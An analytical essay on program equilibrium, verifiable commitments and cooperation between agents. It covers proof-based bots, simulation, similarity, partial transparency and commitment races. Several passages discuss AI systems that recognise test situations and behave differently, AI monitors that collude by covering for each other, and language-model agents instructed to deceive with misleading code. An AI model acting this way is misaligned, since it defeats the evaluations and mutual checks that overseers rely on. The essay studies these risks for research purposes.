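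The Prisoner's Dilemma demands more. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), called people translucent because others can judge their intentions better than by guessing but not with certainty. He compared "straightforward maximisers", who defect whenever it pays, with "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with anyone they take to be a constrained maximiser too. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and is exploited. With the payoffs used here, and 0 for every other meeting, the averages are:

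- constrained maximiser: 2rp − (1 − r)q;
- straightforward maximiser: 3rq.

Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p, are fooled with probability q, and make up a fraction r of the population. They do better than unconstrained maximisers when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2r). If half the population is constrained, they must recognise each other more than twice as often as they are fooled. If only one person in ten is, the ratio must exceed six. For FairBot, q is zero because its proof system is sound, so it does better as soon as there is any other agent with which it can cooperate. Translucent people can be fooled, so they need either good judgement or many other constrained maximisers around them.

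Gauthier's argument also depends on q staying low, although every cheat has a reason to look honest. Robert Frank offered an explanation of how it could stay low in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Someone who would feel guilty about cheating the driver prefers to pay, even if nobody could make him. The emotions behind such behaviour also show in the face and voice, partly through muscles that few people can control at will.

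Frank expected some cheats to remain. Where almost everyone is honest, few people bother to look closely, so cheats who can pass as honest do well and become more common until looking closely is worthwhile again. In a later experiment, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk before they played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The players predicted each other's choices better than chance, though they were often wrong.

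Barasz and colleagues warn against treating two people who see through each other as a pair of FairBots. In their view, the human ability to read others resembles their setting only very slightly, and their results don't apply straightforwardly even to governments and companies, which may be closer to it. The warning is justified, because Löb's theorem requires exact statements about what follows from what. A person who sees an honest face has a reason to raise her estimate of the other's honesty, but she can't use that in a proof.

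### Whether a predictable person should take one box

A person can also face a predictor in Newcomb's problem who forecasts well without proving anything. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that she should take both boxes. He describes predictors that could exist today, which examine people and use statistical patterns in facts such as their age and the courses they have taken. These predictors would be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but Neal sides with CDT for the usual reason that the boxes are already filled when she chooses.

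Neal makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor. He thinks it would have to simulate the person's thoughts, which no present technology can do. If the simulation is conscious, she can't tell whether she is the simulated person, whose choice determines what goes into the box, so even CDT recommends taking one box.

Neal's case is convincing for a predictor that relies on a person's age, since resolving years ago to take one box would not have changed her age. It is weaker for a predictor that can detect the resolution itself, as Ekman might. A firm intention to take one box, if it shows, causes the predictor to fill that box, so even CDT favours forming the intention beforehand. Neal can reply that she should still change her mind once the box is full. But if people like her usually do so, a good predictor will have learned to expect it. The important question for someone in her position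 is whether the forecast responds to her way of choosing, which it can do without a proof.

Many people seem to treat being predicted as a reason in itself to choose differently. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could take a guaranteed dollar as well as an uncertain box. When told that an AI system was predicting their choice, 42% to 45% left the dollar and took only the box, and across two studies the AI framing multiplied the odds of doing so by 3.39. In further scenarios, people took the one-box option in 26.7% of cases when the predictor was an AI, 36.6% when it was a human expert, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. These figures suggest that a predictor can influence people who have seen no proof of its ability, as long as they believe in it, though they don't show that one-boxing is rational.

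### A small program in between

The best reply on behalf of unverifiable agents is that they can have a small program hold the money or take the action for them, so the other party needs a proof only about that program. Program games already work this way. The players may be people whom nobody can verify, but if both submit DupocBots with large enough proof-search budgets, each player gets 2. The agent that got 0 or −1 against FairBot could also submit a DupocBot to act for it.

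The hitchhiker's wallet can work this way even if the passenger is a neural network. The network decides where to go and what to buy, and sends its requests to a payment program. Once the passenger accepts the ride, the program reserves $1,000 and rejects any other request that would spend any of it. The proof covers every request the network could send.

Mathematicians already divide the work this way when they use a proof assistant to check what a language model has written, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes. The work on safeNLP similarly suggests placing small verified networks in front of larger language systems to screen their inputs.

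The arrangement binds only actions that pass through the program, so the agent must have no other way to act. Wadhwa and colleagues note that when a model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them can remove the filters around it. A wallet is harder to bypass than a filter because the program holds a key that the network has never had. A program with sole control over a door or a machine would also be harder to bypass.

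The program also has to detect when its rule applies. The passenger owes the payment once it reaches town, but if it reports its own location, it can claim never to have arrived. The driver would want the program to read a signal that the passenger can't alter. This is manageable for a promise that depends on location, but much harder for one such as "I will give you honest advice", where the program would have to assess the advice.

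A program can block an action or transfer what it holds, but it can't supply effort or skill. If the passenger had promised to repair the driver's car instead of paying her, the program could at most hold a deposit from the passenger and give it to the driver if the car still didn't start. Like a contract, the deposit gives the passenger a reason to do the work, but it doesn't prove that the work will be done.

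The passenger can also do harm that has nothing to do with the promise. Suppose the driver is certain to receive the $1,000 fare and the drive costs her nothing, but a passenger who robs her on the way takes $20,000. She gains on average only if the chance of a robbery is below 5%, and the proof about the wallet doesn't help her estimate that chance.

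## Checks weaker than proof

The driver can get a proof about her passenger's wallet, but she needs other evidence to judge whether the passenger will rob her. An agent that nobody can reason about formally may still let others run it, compare it with themselves, test it or read its code. How much cooperation such a check can support depends largely on whether the agent could change what it will do without changing the check's result.

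The weakest check is to search the opponent's code for words that suggest it will cooperate. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that several entries in an early tournament did this. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the words and defected anyway. Filan, who had entered a later tournament with tight limits on program length and running time, thought such tricks were better than nothing under those limits, though that is probably true only until someone copies the words.

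### Running the opponent

Running a program shows what it does, however its code is written. The obstacle is that two programs that each begin by running the other never finish. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld got around this with a program that leaves a little to chance, the ε-grounded FairBot:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do what it does.

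When two of these programs meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the average number of runs, counting the first, is 1/ε. The chain has no maximum length, but when ε is 0.05 it averages 20 runs and exceeds 100 less than 1% of the time. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both players always cooperate. If the programs instead defected with probability ε and otherwise copied, they would always defect.

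To see whether defecting pays, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, because the run it copies is a fresh sample of the opponent's behaviour. With the usual payoffs, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and gives up 1 if he cooperates himself. The opponent therefore gets

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

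This increases with p as long as ε is below 2/3, so the opponent does best by always cooperating.

| ε | Average runs against a copy | Defector gets | Program gets against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.67 |

A defector can exploit this program with probability ε, whereas no one can exploit FairBot. A designer can make the loss as small as she likes, but a smaller loss requires longer chains.

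Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. The chance of another simulated run, 1 − ε, has to be above one in three, the same threshold as for the chance of another round in tit-for-tat. The simulated rounds take the place of repeated play, which two strangers won't have.

The program also gets along with most of the proof-based ones, as Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed. Take its match with DupocBot, ignoring the limit on proof length:

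1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates by chance or copies.
3. So a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make it cooperate. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, and both cooperate.

CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because line 2, with CIMCIC in DupocBot's place, is the statement it looks for. PrudentBot is harder to satisfy because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector, and the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with one. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against the unconditional defector with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, the two programs cooperate when θ is 0.95 or less. If θ is instead 0.99, PrudentBot defects and gets 0.15 on average, while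 FairBot gets −0.05. CliqueBot defects against all of these programs, since none of them is a copy of it.

This compatibility is encouraging for designers who can't agree on a method in advance. But it doesn't reduce the computation DupocBot's proof search needs, and whoever runs DupocBot still has to wait for the search to finish.

An opaque agent has to supply a copy that others can run. A neural network can do this even if nobody understands its weights. If its owner doesn't want to hand over the weights, the two sides could run the copies inside a trusted execution environment. The copy must also behave as the original will, and it must halt. A program that stalls whenever someone runs it would force the other side to set a time limit and choose a default.

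### Simulation with more than two players

With three players, each program has to run two others. Every run then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05, so the number of runs tends to grow, possibly forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by having each program first draw a random step number. At step 0 it acts immediately. At any later step, it runs all the programs at every earlier step and responds to the whole history. Each program takes its random numbers as an input, so a program that runs another can choose numbers that put the other at an earlier step. Many of the runs are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the average running time finite.

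The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on whether they all draw on the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they do, simulation can support almost every outcome that comparing source code can. The players can reach any combination of average payoffs they could jointly produce, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on him.

Without shared random numbers, the same result holds for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. In one example, each of two workers can either give all three players 3 or take 8 for himself, and a supervisor can move 3 from one worker to the other. If the supervisor ran only one worker and saw him take the 8, she couldn't tell whether he was the first to do so or was retaliating against the other worker. With the full history, she can tell whom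 to punish. A worker who takes the 8 gains 5, but he loses 3 if the other worker notices and stops giving, and another 3 if the supervisor notices and moves it away from him. Each of them notices with probability at least 1 − ε, so cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

Other games are harder. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces and would get 10 each by cooperating. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. So two pirates must hire lawyers at the same time to deter the third.

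Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and his program makes the same choice in every simulation of a given run. The other two each detect this with probability at most 3/4, independently of each other. Both therefore hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of cases, and he then gets 9. In the other cases he gets 13 on average, because he gets 14 when he defects, three times out of four, and 10 otherwise. His overall average is at least 10.75, compared with 10 for cooperating. If the others punish him by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, he gets slightly less, but still more than 10.

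Cooper and colleagues show that no program that relies only on simulation can fix this without shared random numbers. A program can observe only what others do at earlier steps than its own. Let t be the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose he defects whenever he is at step t or later. He gains 4 by defecting and loses 1 if he is punished, so to deter him pirate 2 must be past step t at least 3/4 of the time. But then pirate 2 could defect whenever he is past step t, and to deter him pirate 1 would have to be at least two steps past t just as often, which contradicts the choice of t.

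Running an opponent more than once can help. In a trust game that resembles the driver's situation, player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and he returns $4 with probability f and otherwise keeps everything.

- If she runs his program once and sends the money only if that run returns it, he gets f(6 − 4f) on average. This is highest when f is 3/4, so he does better by cheating a quarter of the time.
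- If she runs it twice, with independent random numbers, and requires both runs to return the money, he gets f²(6 − 4f). This is highest when f is 1, so he does best by being honest.

In the desert case, one run of the passenger's program would be enough. The ride is worth a thousand times the fare to him, so he would lose far more from any reduction in his chance of a lift than he could save by sometimes refusing to pay.

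### Agents that see only how alike they are

Agents may be unable to run each other but still know that they are similar, for example because their developers used the same code base. Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues study this situation in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are.

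In the simplest example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number he sees is no higher than it. That number is the difference between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn separately for each player and uniformly between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers his to 0.8 to defect more often. The thresholds now differ by 0.2, so he cooperates 60% of the time and the other player 80%. With the usual payoffs, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 when he cooperates himself, so the player who lowered his threshold now gets 3 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.8 on average, less than the 2 he got before.

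In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual argument for cooperating with someone like oneself treats one's own choice as evidence of the other's. Lewis thought of the prisoners as replicas of each other, but he rejected that argument as a causal decision theorist. Here, however, a player's choice of policy causally affects the number that the other policy receives, so causal decision theory also recommends keeping the high threshold.

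But likeness alone doesn't guarantee the best outcome. If both players choose a threshold of 0.5, each cooperates half the time, and neither gains by raising or lowering his threshold alone. It is also an equilibrium for both players to choose thresholds of 0 or below and always defect. The shape of the noise matters too. If cooperating gives the other player 2 instead of 3 and the noise follows a normal distribution, no equilibrium has the players cooperating more than half the time.

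*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that some measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to. This result is weaker than it sounds because the measure used in the proof only checks whether both players submit the prescribed policies, returning 0 if they do and 1 otherwise, much as CliqueBot checks for an exact copy of itself. A second theorem is more useful because it restricts the measure to those that behave like an ordinary notion of similarity. Under that restriction, in a symmetric game where each action contributes separately to the payoffs, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. The players therefore have less to bargain over than if they could read each other's source code, which allows many unequal equilibria.

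The same work includes early experiments on whether agents can learn to cooperate this way. Two policies took turns adjusting to each other, and when they started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. When Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues first trained each policy to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random policies, pairs of these policies settled into partial cooperation. The experiments show that cooperation taught in pretraining can survive when each side pursues its own payoff, but not that self-interested learners would discover it on their own.

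### Changes that the other side cannot see

Simulation and similarity both depend on the other side noticing when a player switches to a less cooperative program. Duclaux and colleagues work out what happens when the other side can't detect the switch. In their model of partial transparency, a program receives a signal instead of its opponent's source code. The signal lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each.

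A player has undetectable deviations if he can always make a hidden change of the following kind. Take any program he might submit, any signal it might receive, and any action. He can then submit another program that looks the same to his opponent but takes that action on that signal. **If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game.** ("Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.)

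The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but one player's action is not his best reply to what the other does.
2. He switches to a program that looks the same and takes the best reply.
3. The other program receives the same signal as before, so it does the same as before.
4. He has gained by switching, so the programs were not in equilibrium after all.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so only mutual defection remains. This is true even if only one player can deviate undetectably and the other's program is readable. By the same argument, the player who can deviate undetectably defects in any pure equilibrium. The other player then defects too, because cooperating would give −1, while submitting an unconditional defector always gives at least 0.

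The theorem applies directly to black-box testing, where the tester sees only how an agent responds to a set of test inputs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the agent can then change its behaviour on every other input without anyone noticing. Suppose the driver tests a copy of her passenger in a thousand simulated arrivals in town, and the copy pays every time. If the passenger can recognise the real town by a detail missing from the simulations, the driver has learned nothing about what it will do there, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

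Tests of a passenger are informative if it can't tell them from the real situation. A passenger that 5% of the time refuses to pay would have only about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 independent tests. The ε-grounded FairBot relies on this condition, because it gives its opponent exactly the input the opponent receives in the real game, and nothing in that input reveals whether the run counts. People who test AI systems can't easily arrange this, and Duclaux and colleagues note that researchers have the same worry about models that recognise evaluations.

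One option is to examine a network's internal computation instead of its behaviour. Some researchers expect that interpretability tools could reveal features of this computation that others can base their decisions on. An agent could evade such a tool only by changing what it will do without changing the features the tool measures. The theorem doesn't settle whether that is hard for a network trained to do it.

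### How much transparency is enough

Most real signals lie between the two extremes, so Duclaux and colleagues also measured how cooperation changes as a signal becomes more informative. They used the eight programs from their study of full transparency, adapted to act on a signal. An adapted program works out which programs on the list it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their combined probability is at least α, the confidence it requires.

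A signal's transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that it removes, from 0 for an uninformative signal to 1 for one that identifies the opponent exactly. In one family of signals, programs count as similar if they act alike against the same opponents, and in the other, if their code has a similar structure.

- At a required confidence of 0.8, with signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. A fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48.
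- At a required confidence of 0.5, full cooperation appears at 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and at 0.07 for signals based on code.
- At a required confidence of 1, it appears only under full transparency.

The change is abrupt in simulated populations too. Every population ends in full cooperation once transparency reaches the threshold, and none does below it. Most populations below the threshold end in mutual defection, but when signals are based on behaviour, populations in three narrow ranges of low transparency cycle without settling.

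These figures suggest that cooperation doesn't require complete knowledge of the opponent, but they are not estimates for real agents. The players choose from eight programs that everyone knows, and nobody can write a ninth that imitates a cooperative one. This probably makes the signals based on code look better than they are. A threshold of 0.07 is low, but the appearance of code is easy to copy, as the winner of the early tournament showed.

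The scale also doesn't show which programs a signal fails to distinguish. Suppose a signal identifies six of the eight programs exactly but can't distinguish DupocBot from an unconditional defector. If the programs are equally likely, the signal removes about 92% of the uncertainty, measured in bits as usual. But a player could still replace DupocBot with the defector unnoticed. Similarly, knowing almost everything about her passenger is of little use to the driver if she can't see whether the passenger will pay.

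A partly informed DupocBot also loses its guarantee. Its proofs are still sound, but they are about the programs on its list, and its actual opponent may be one that it couldn't prove would cooperate. The proofs also assume that each listed program can identify its opponent exactly, which it usually can't.

The thresholds also depend on whether there are short proofs that a proof search has failed, which is an open question. If there are, the programs still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. There is also no theorem that more transparency always allows more cooperation. A more informative signal makes betrayal easier to detect, but it also changes every program's input and may change what the programs do.

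More cooperation is not always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues have in mind AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, where cooperation would mean covering for each other. A designer who wants such systems to report one another would try to keep transparency between them below the threshold.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

A language model can read an opponent's code and predict what it will do without proving anything. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how accurate such predictions are. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. They then ran the programs to get the correct answers.

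| Model | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models evidently followed the logic of the code, since they did almost as well when the names were scrambled. They made more mistakes on programs that act partly at random.

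An accuracy of 88% could support a good deal of cooperation. If readers were right this often about every kind of program, two of them would recognise each other in about 77% of their meetings, and a cheat would fool one of them 12% of the time. The first rate is about 6.5 times the second. In Gauthier's model of people who can partly read each other, this ratio has to exceed six when only one player in ten is a conditional cooperator, so these readers would do slightly better than cheats.

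The models would probably do worse in practice. The test asked how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, which is simpler than how it will treat the reader. More importantly, none of the programs was written to mislead a language model. A cheat who knows which model will read his code can privately try different versions until the model approves one that defects, which gives him something close to an undetectable deviation. The models in the test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones presumably read code better, but the cheat can use them too.

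Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write the programs. Two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds of a game, and the programs could read each other's code as they played. Each agent then saw the other's program and the results, and wrote a new program. A match consisted of ten of these cycles, and the researchers repeated every pairing ten times. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

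Each agent had one of three instructions: to maximise its score, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent (the cooperative agents), or to maximise it using deception where that helped (the deceptive agents). All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents. The cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two types, and the deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents. A second model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in each program. By its classification, cooperative agents mostly defended themselves against the opponent's previous program, and only deceptive agents made much use of feints (code written to mislead).

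The researchers also calculated which types of agent would spread if higher-scoring types became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Repeated play may explain the cooperation in these results, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as approximate program equilibria. The agents met repeatedly, both within each program's ten rounds and across the ten cycles, and repetition can sustain cooperation without anyone reading source code. The programs' behaviour fits this explanation, since they analysed the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler over time and came to resemble tit-for-tat, which depends only on past moves. A one-shot game would be a better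 test of whether reading the code makes the difference.

Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase cooperation among the most capable language models too, but they tested only the eight simple programs. A model that writes a program to act for it gives its partner something easier to check than its weights. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner give this as a reason to study such games, but they did not try to verify any of the programs and leave open whether machine-checked proofs could verify code written by language models.

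## Threats, exploitation and bargaining between verifiable agents

Proofs can make threats credible as well as promises. Suppose the driver in the desert is a machine that demands $900,000 for the ride, and the stranded hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000 and can bind himself to pay. With an ordinary driver, he could offer $1,000 and wait, because she would rather take it than drive off with nothing. But if he can prove from the machine's program that it leaves behind everyone who refuses to pay $900,000, he has to pay that much to survive.

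In bargaining, both sides prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about which deal. Each wants to make the other adapt to its program.

### What programs can enforce

Suppose two players divide $100. Each submits a program that reads the other's program and demands a share. If the demands add up to $100 or less, each player gets the share their program demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. The first player's program demands $90 if the other program always demands $10, and otherwise demands $100. The second player then does best to submit a program that always demands $10, because any other program gets nothing. The first player can't get more than $90 against that program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

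If the second program always demanded $50, the first could take the remaining $50, but it demands $100 instead, which costs its owner $50. The program can't relent at that point, but a person might, and an opponent who expected him to relent would have no reason to settle for $10.

A 90–10 split would be an equilibrium of this game even if nobody could read programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, programs create unequal equilibria that the original game lacks. Suppose the players agree on two programs. When these face each other, the first player's program defects 60% of the time and the second player's always cooperates. Each program always defects if the other's text is not the agreed one. The first player gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6 on average, and the second gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. The first player exploits the second, who would still get at most 0 by submitting any other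 program.

Game theorists call the general result a folk theorem, after a similar one about repeated games that they knew before anyone published it. **Any average payoffs the players could jointly produce are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what he can guarantee himself.** The programs follow an agreed plan if both players submit the agreed programs. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program holds him to the minimum he can guarantee himself.

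Tennenholtz proved part of this in 2004, for players who randomise independently of each other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, removed that restriction for two-player games. One of their examples shows why it matters:

| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee himself 2 by fighting. If a coin decides who fights and who relinquishes, each gets 5 on average. If they randomise independently, the most they can both get on average is 3.125, by each relinquishing with probability 3/8. To replace the coin, each player submits a random number between 0 and 1 with his program. The programs add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. The first player fights if the result is below one half, and the second fights otherwise. Neither player can rig the result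 as long as the other's number is random.

The theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller who each choose from a large stack of contracts and have a deal only if they choose the same one. Talking first would help, but the players would then start bargaining over which contract to choose. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot, which also rely on proof search, turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without resolving them.

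An agreement that suits both players can harm people outside the game. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on retailers that promise to match any competitor's price. If every retailer makes this promise, each does best to charge the monopoly price.

### No program is best against everyone

A designer can't avoid these problems by finding a program that does at least as well as any other against every opponent, because no such program exists. TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, shows this because it cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with an unconditional defector.

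- Against an unconditional defector, the best possible payoff is 0, and a program gets it only by defecting.
- If a program defects there, a sound system can't prove that it cooperates, so TrollBot defects against it and it gets at most 0.
- A program that provably cooperates with the defector gets −1 there, but it can get 3 from TrollBot by defecting against it.

No program can score both 0 against the defector and 3 against TrollBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both score 0 against TrollBot, while an unconditional cooperator scores 2.

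One could object that TrollBot is unfair. Oesterheld and Filan discuss a similar complaint in decision theory, where any theory looks bad if someone punches the people who follow it. The usual answer is to count only situations where the outcome depends on what an agent does, not on how it decides. Oesterheld doubts that this is enough. TrollBot is evidence for his view, since it responds only to behaviour and so this rule would not exclude it.

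Even if nobody ever built a TrollBot, the same difficulty would arise in bargaining, between opponents that people have good reason to build. Take two programs for dividing $100 in whole dollars:

| | Opponent always demands $90 | Opponent demands the most that the program will give up |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes whatever is left** | $10 | $1 |
| **Always demands $50** | $0 | $50 |

A cleverer program might accept whatever a fixed demand leaves it, but insist on $50 against an opponent that adapts to it. Its opponents would then do best to submit a fixed demand of $99.

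### The race to commit first

If the other side will adapt to a fixed demand, each side has a reason to fix its demand first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that consider only the future consequences of their actions. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so the first to throw out her steering wheel wins.

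Whether an agent commits "first" can depend on what it knows when it chooses, rather than on when it chooses. An agent adapts to the commitments it has learned about by then, so learning about the other side can weaken its bargaining position. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the game or its opponent.

Suppose each party to the $100 split can either lock in a demand for $90 now or wait. If only one locks in, it gets $90 and the other gets the remaining $10. If both wait, they talk and get $50 each. If both lock in, they get nothing. Let c be the chance that the other party locks in.

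- Locking in yields 90(1 − c) on average.
- Waiting yields 10c + 50(1 − c).

Locking in is better whenever the chance that the other agent locks in is below 80%. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each locks in 80% of the time, so they clash in 64% of cases. Each gets $18 on average, but would get $50 if both waited.

Agents with good intentions can still clash. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose they divide $100, but the second party has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party about $67 and the second about $33. If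 each party commits to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about $117, and each regards the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to make such commitments can miss the danger, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to see it. Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people, who usually have reputations to protect and find it hard to bind themselves. A designer can bind a program by editing a line, so such fights could be more common among programs. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one. Its size depends on whether agents that could commit early would also have time to inspect each other first.

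An agent could also protect itself by committing before it reads anyone else's program. Another agent's earlier commitment then can't influence it, but two agents that both do this can still make incompatible demands. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this defence. Its author later reported a possibly fatal flaw and now claims only that his proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating.

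### Commitments with conditions

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni considers two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit to 60% before either finds out. One remedy is to make the commitments conditional, so that each AI promises to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other's. But a party that expects its opponent to withdraw has a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

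It is safer to demand a fair share from a program that accepts the same division and to refuse any deal with other programs. This policy doesn't reward high demands. But the parties have to agree beforehand on what is fair, and each has to verify the other's commitment before its own takes effect. A compulsory delay would give them time to check, as long as neither can make a binding commitment outside the procedure.

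A second remedy is for an agent to commit early but promise to give way to any party that has considered everything it considered and more. A party that took longer to think would then no longer lose to a hasty one. Each agent must be able to verify what the other knew when it committed, which is much harder than verifying the commitment itself. DiGiovanni mentions as a speculative possibility that advanced AIs might respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind each other's commitments. The remedy also works only if the better-informed party doesn't simply demand everything, and being better informed doesn't make a party fairer. It offers no protection against a hasty opponent that hasn't adopted it.

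### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

The remaining remedy lets the parties keep their demands but makes failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery for it, with each party's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Each can expect the same share of the territory without the damage of fighting.

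DiGiovanni and colleagues show how programs could arrange this. In their Scheduling Game, two assistants choose a time for their employers to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. A renegotiating program works as follows:

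1. It has a default program, such as one that insists on its employer's favourite slot.
2. If the other program also renegotiates, it works out what the two defaults would do together.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part.
4. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

If both programs propose the third slot as the improvement, each employer gets 1. But one program might propose the third slot and the other a coin toss between the first two, which is worth 2 to each. The parties then have to bargain over which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

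They prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player is willing to use a program of this kind that guarantees him at least his worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. (An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.) In the Scheduling Game, that payoff is 1, the same as a player would get by giving in completely.

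How much the guarantee helps depends on how bad conflict is compared with giving in. In the $100 split, giving the other player everything is also efficient, so the guarantee is $0, no better than no deal. In a war that would leave both sides worse off than surrender, the guarantee could help a great deal.

The result assumes that players submit their programs independently, can read exactly how each program would respond to others, and don't expect opponents to punish a willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now says that the algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback even to opponents that bargain harder. Making the offer conditional seems to be a simple fix, but he has not confirmed that it works.

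If failing to reach a deal does less harm, agents may also demand more, as insurance can make people careless. DiGiovanni suggests that agents agree to renegotiate only with opponents whose demands would have been the same without the agreement. An agent then has to verify what its opponent would have demanded in a situation that didn't arise, which is difficult for anything more complicated than a short program.

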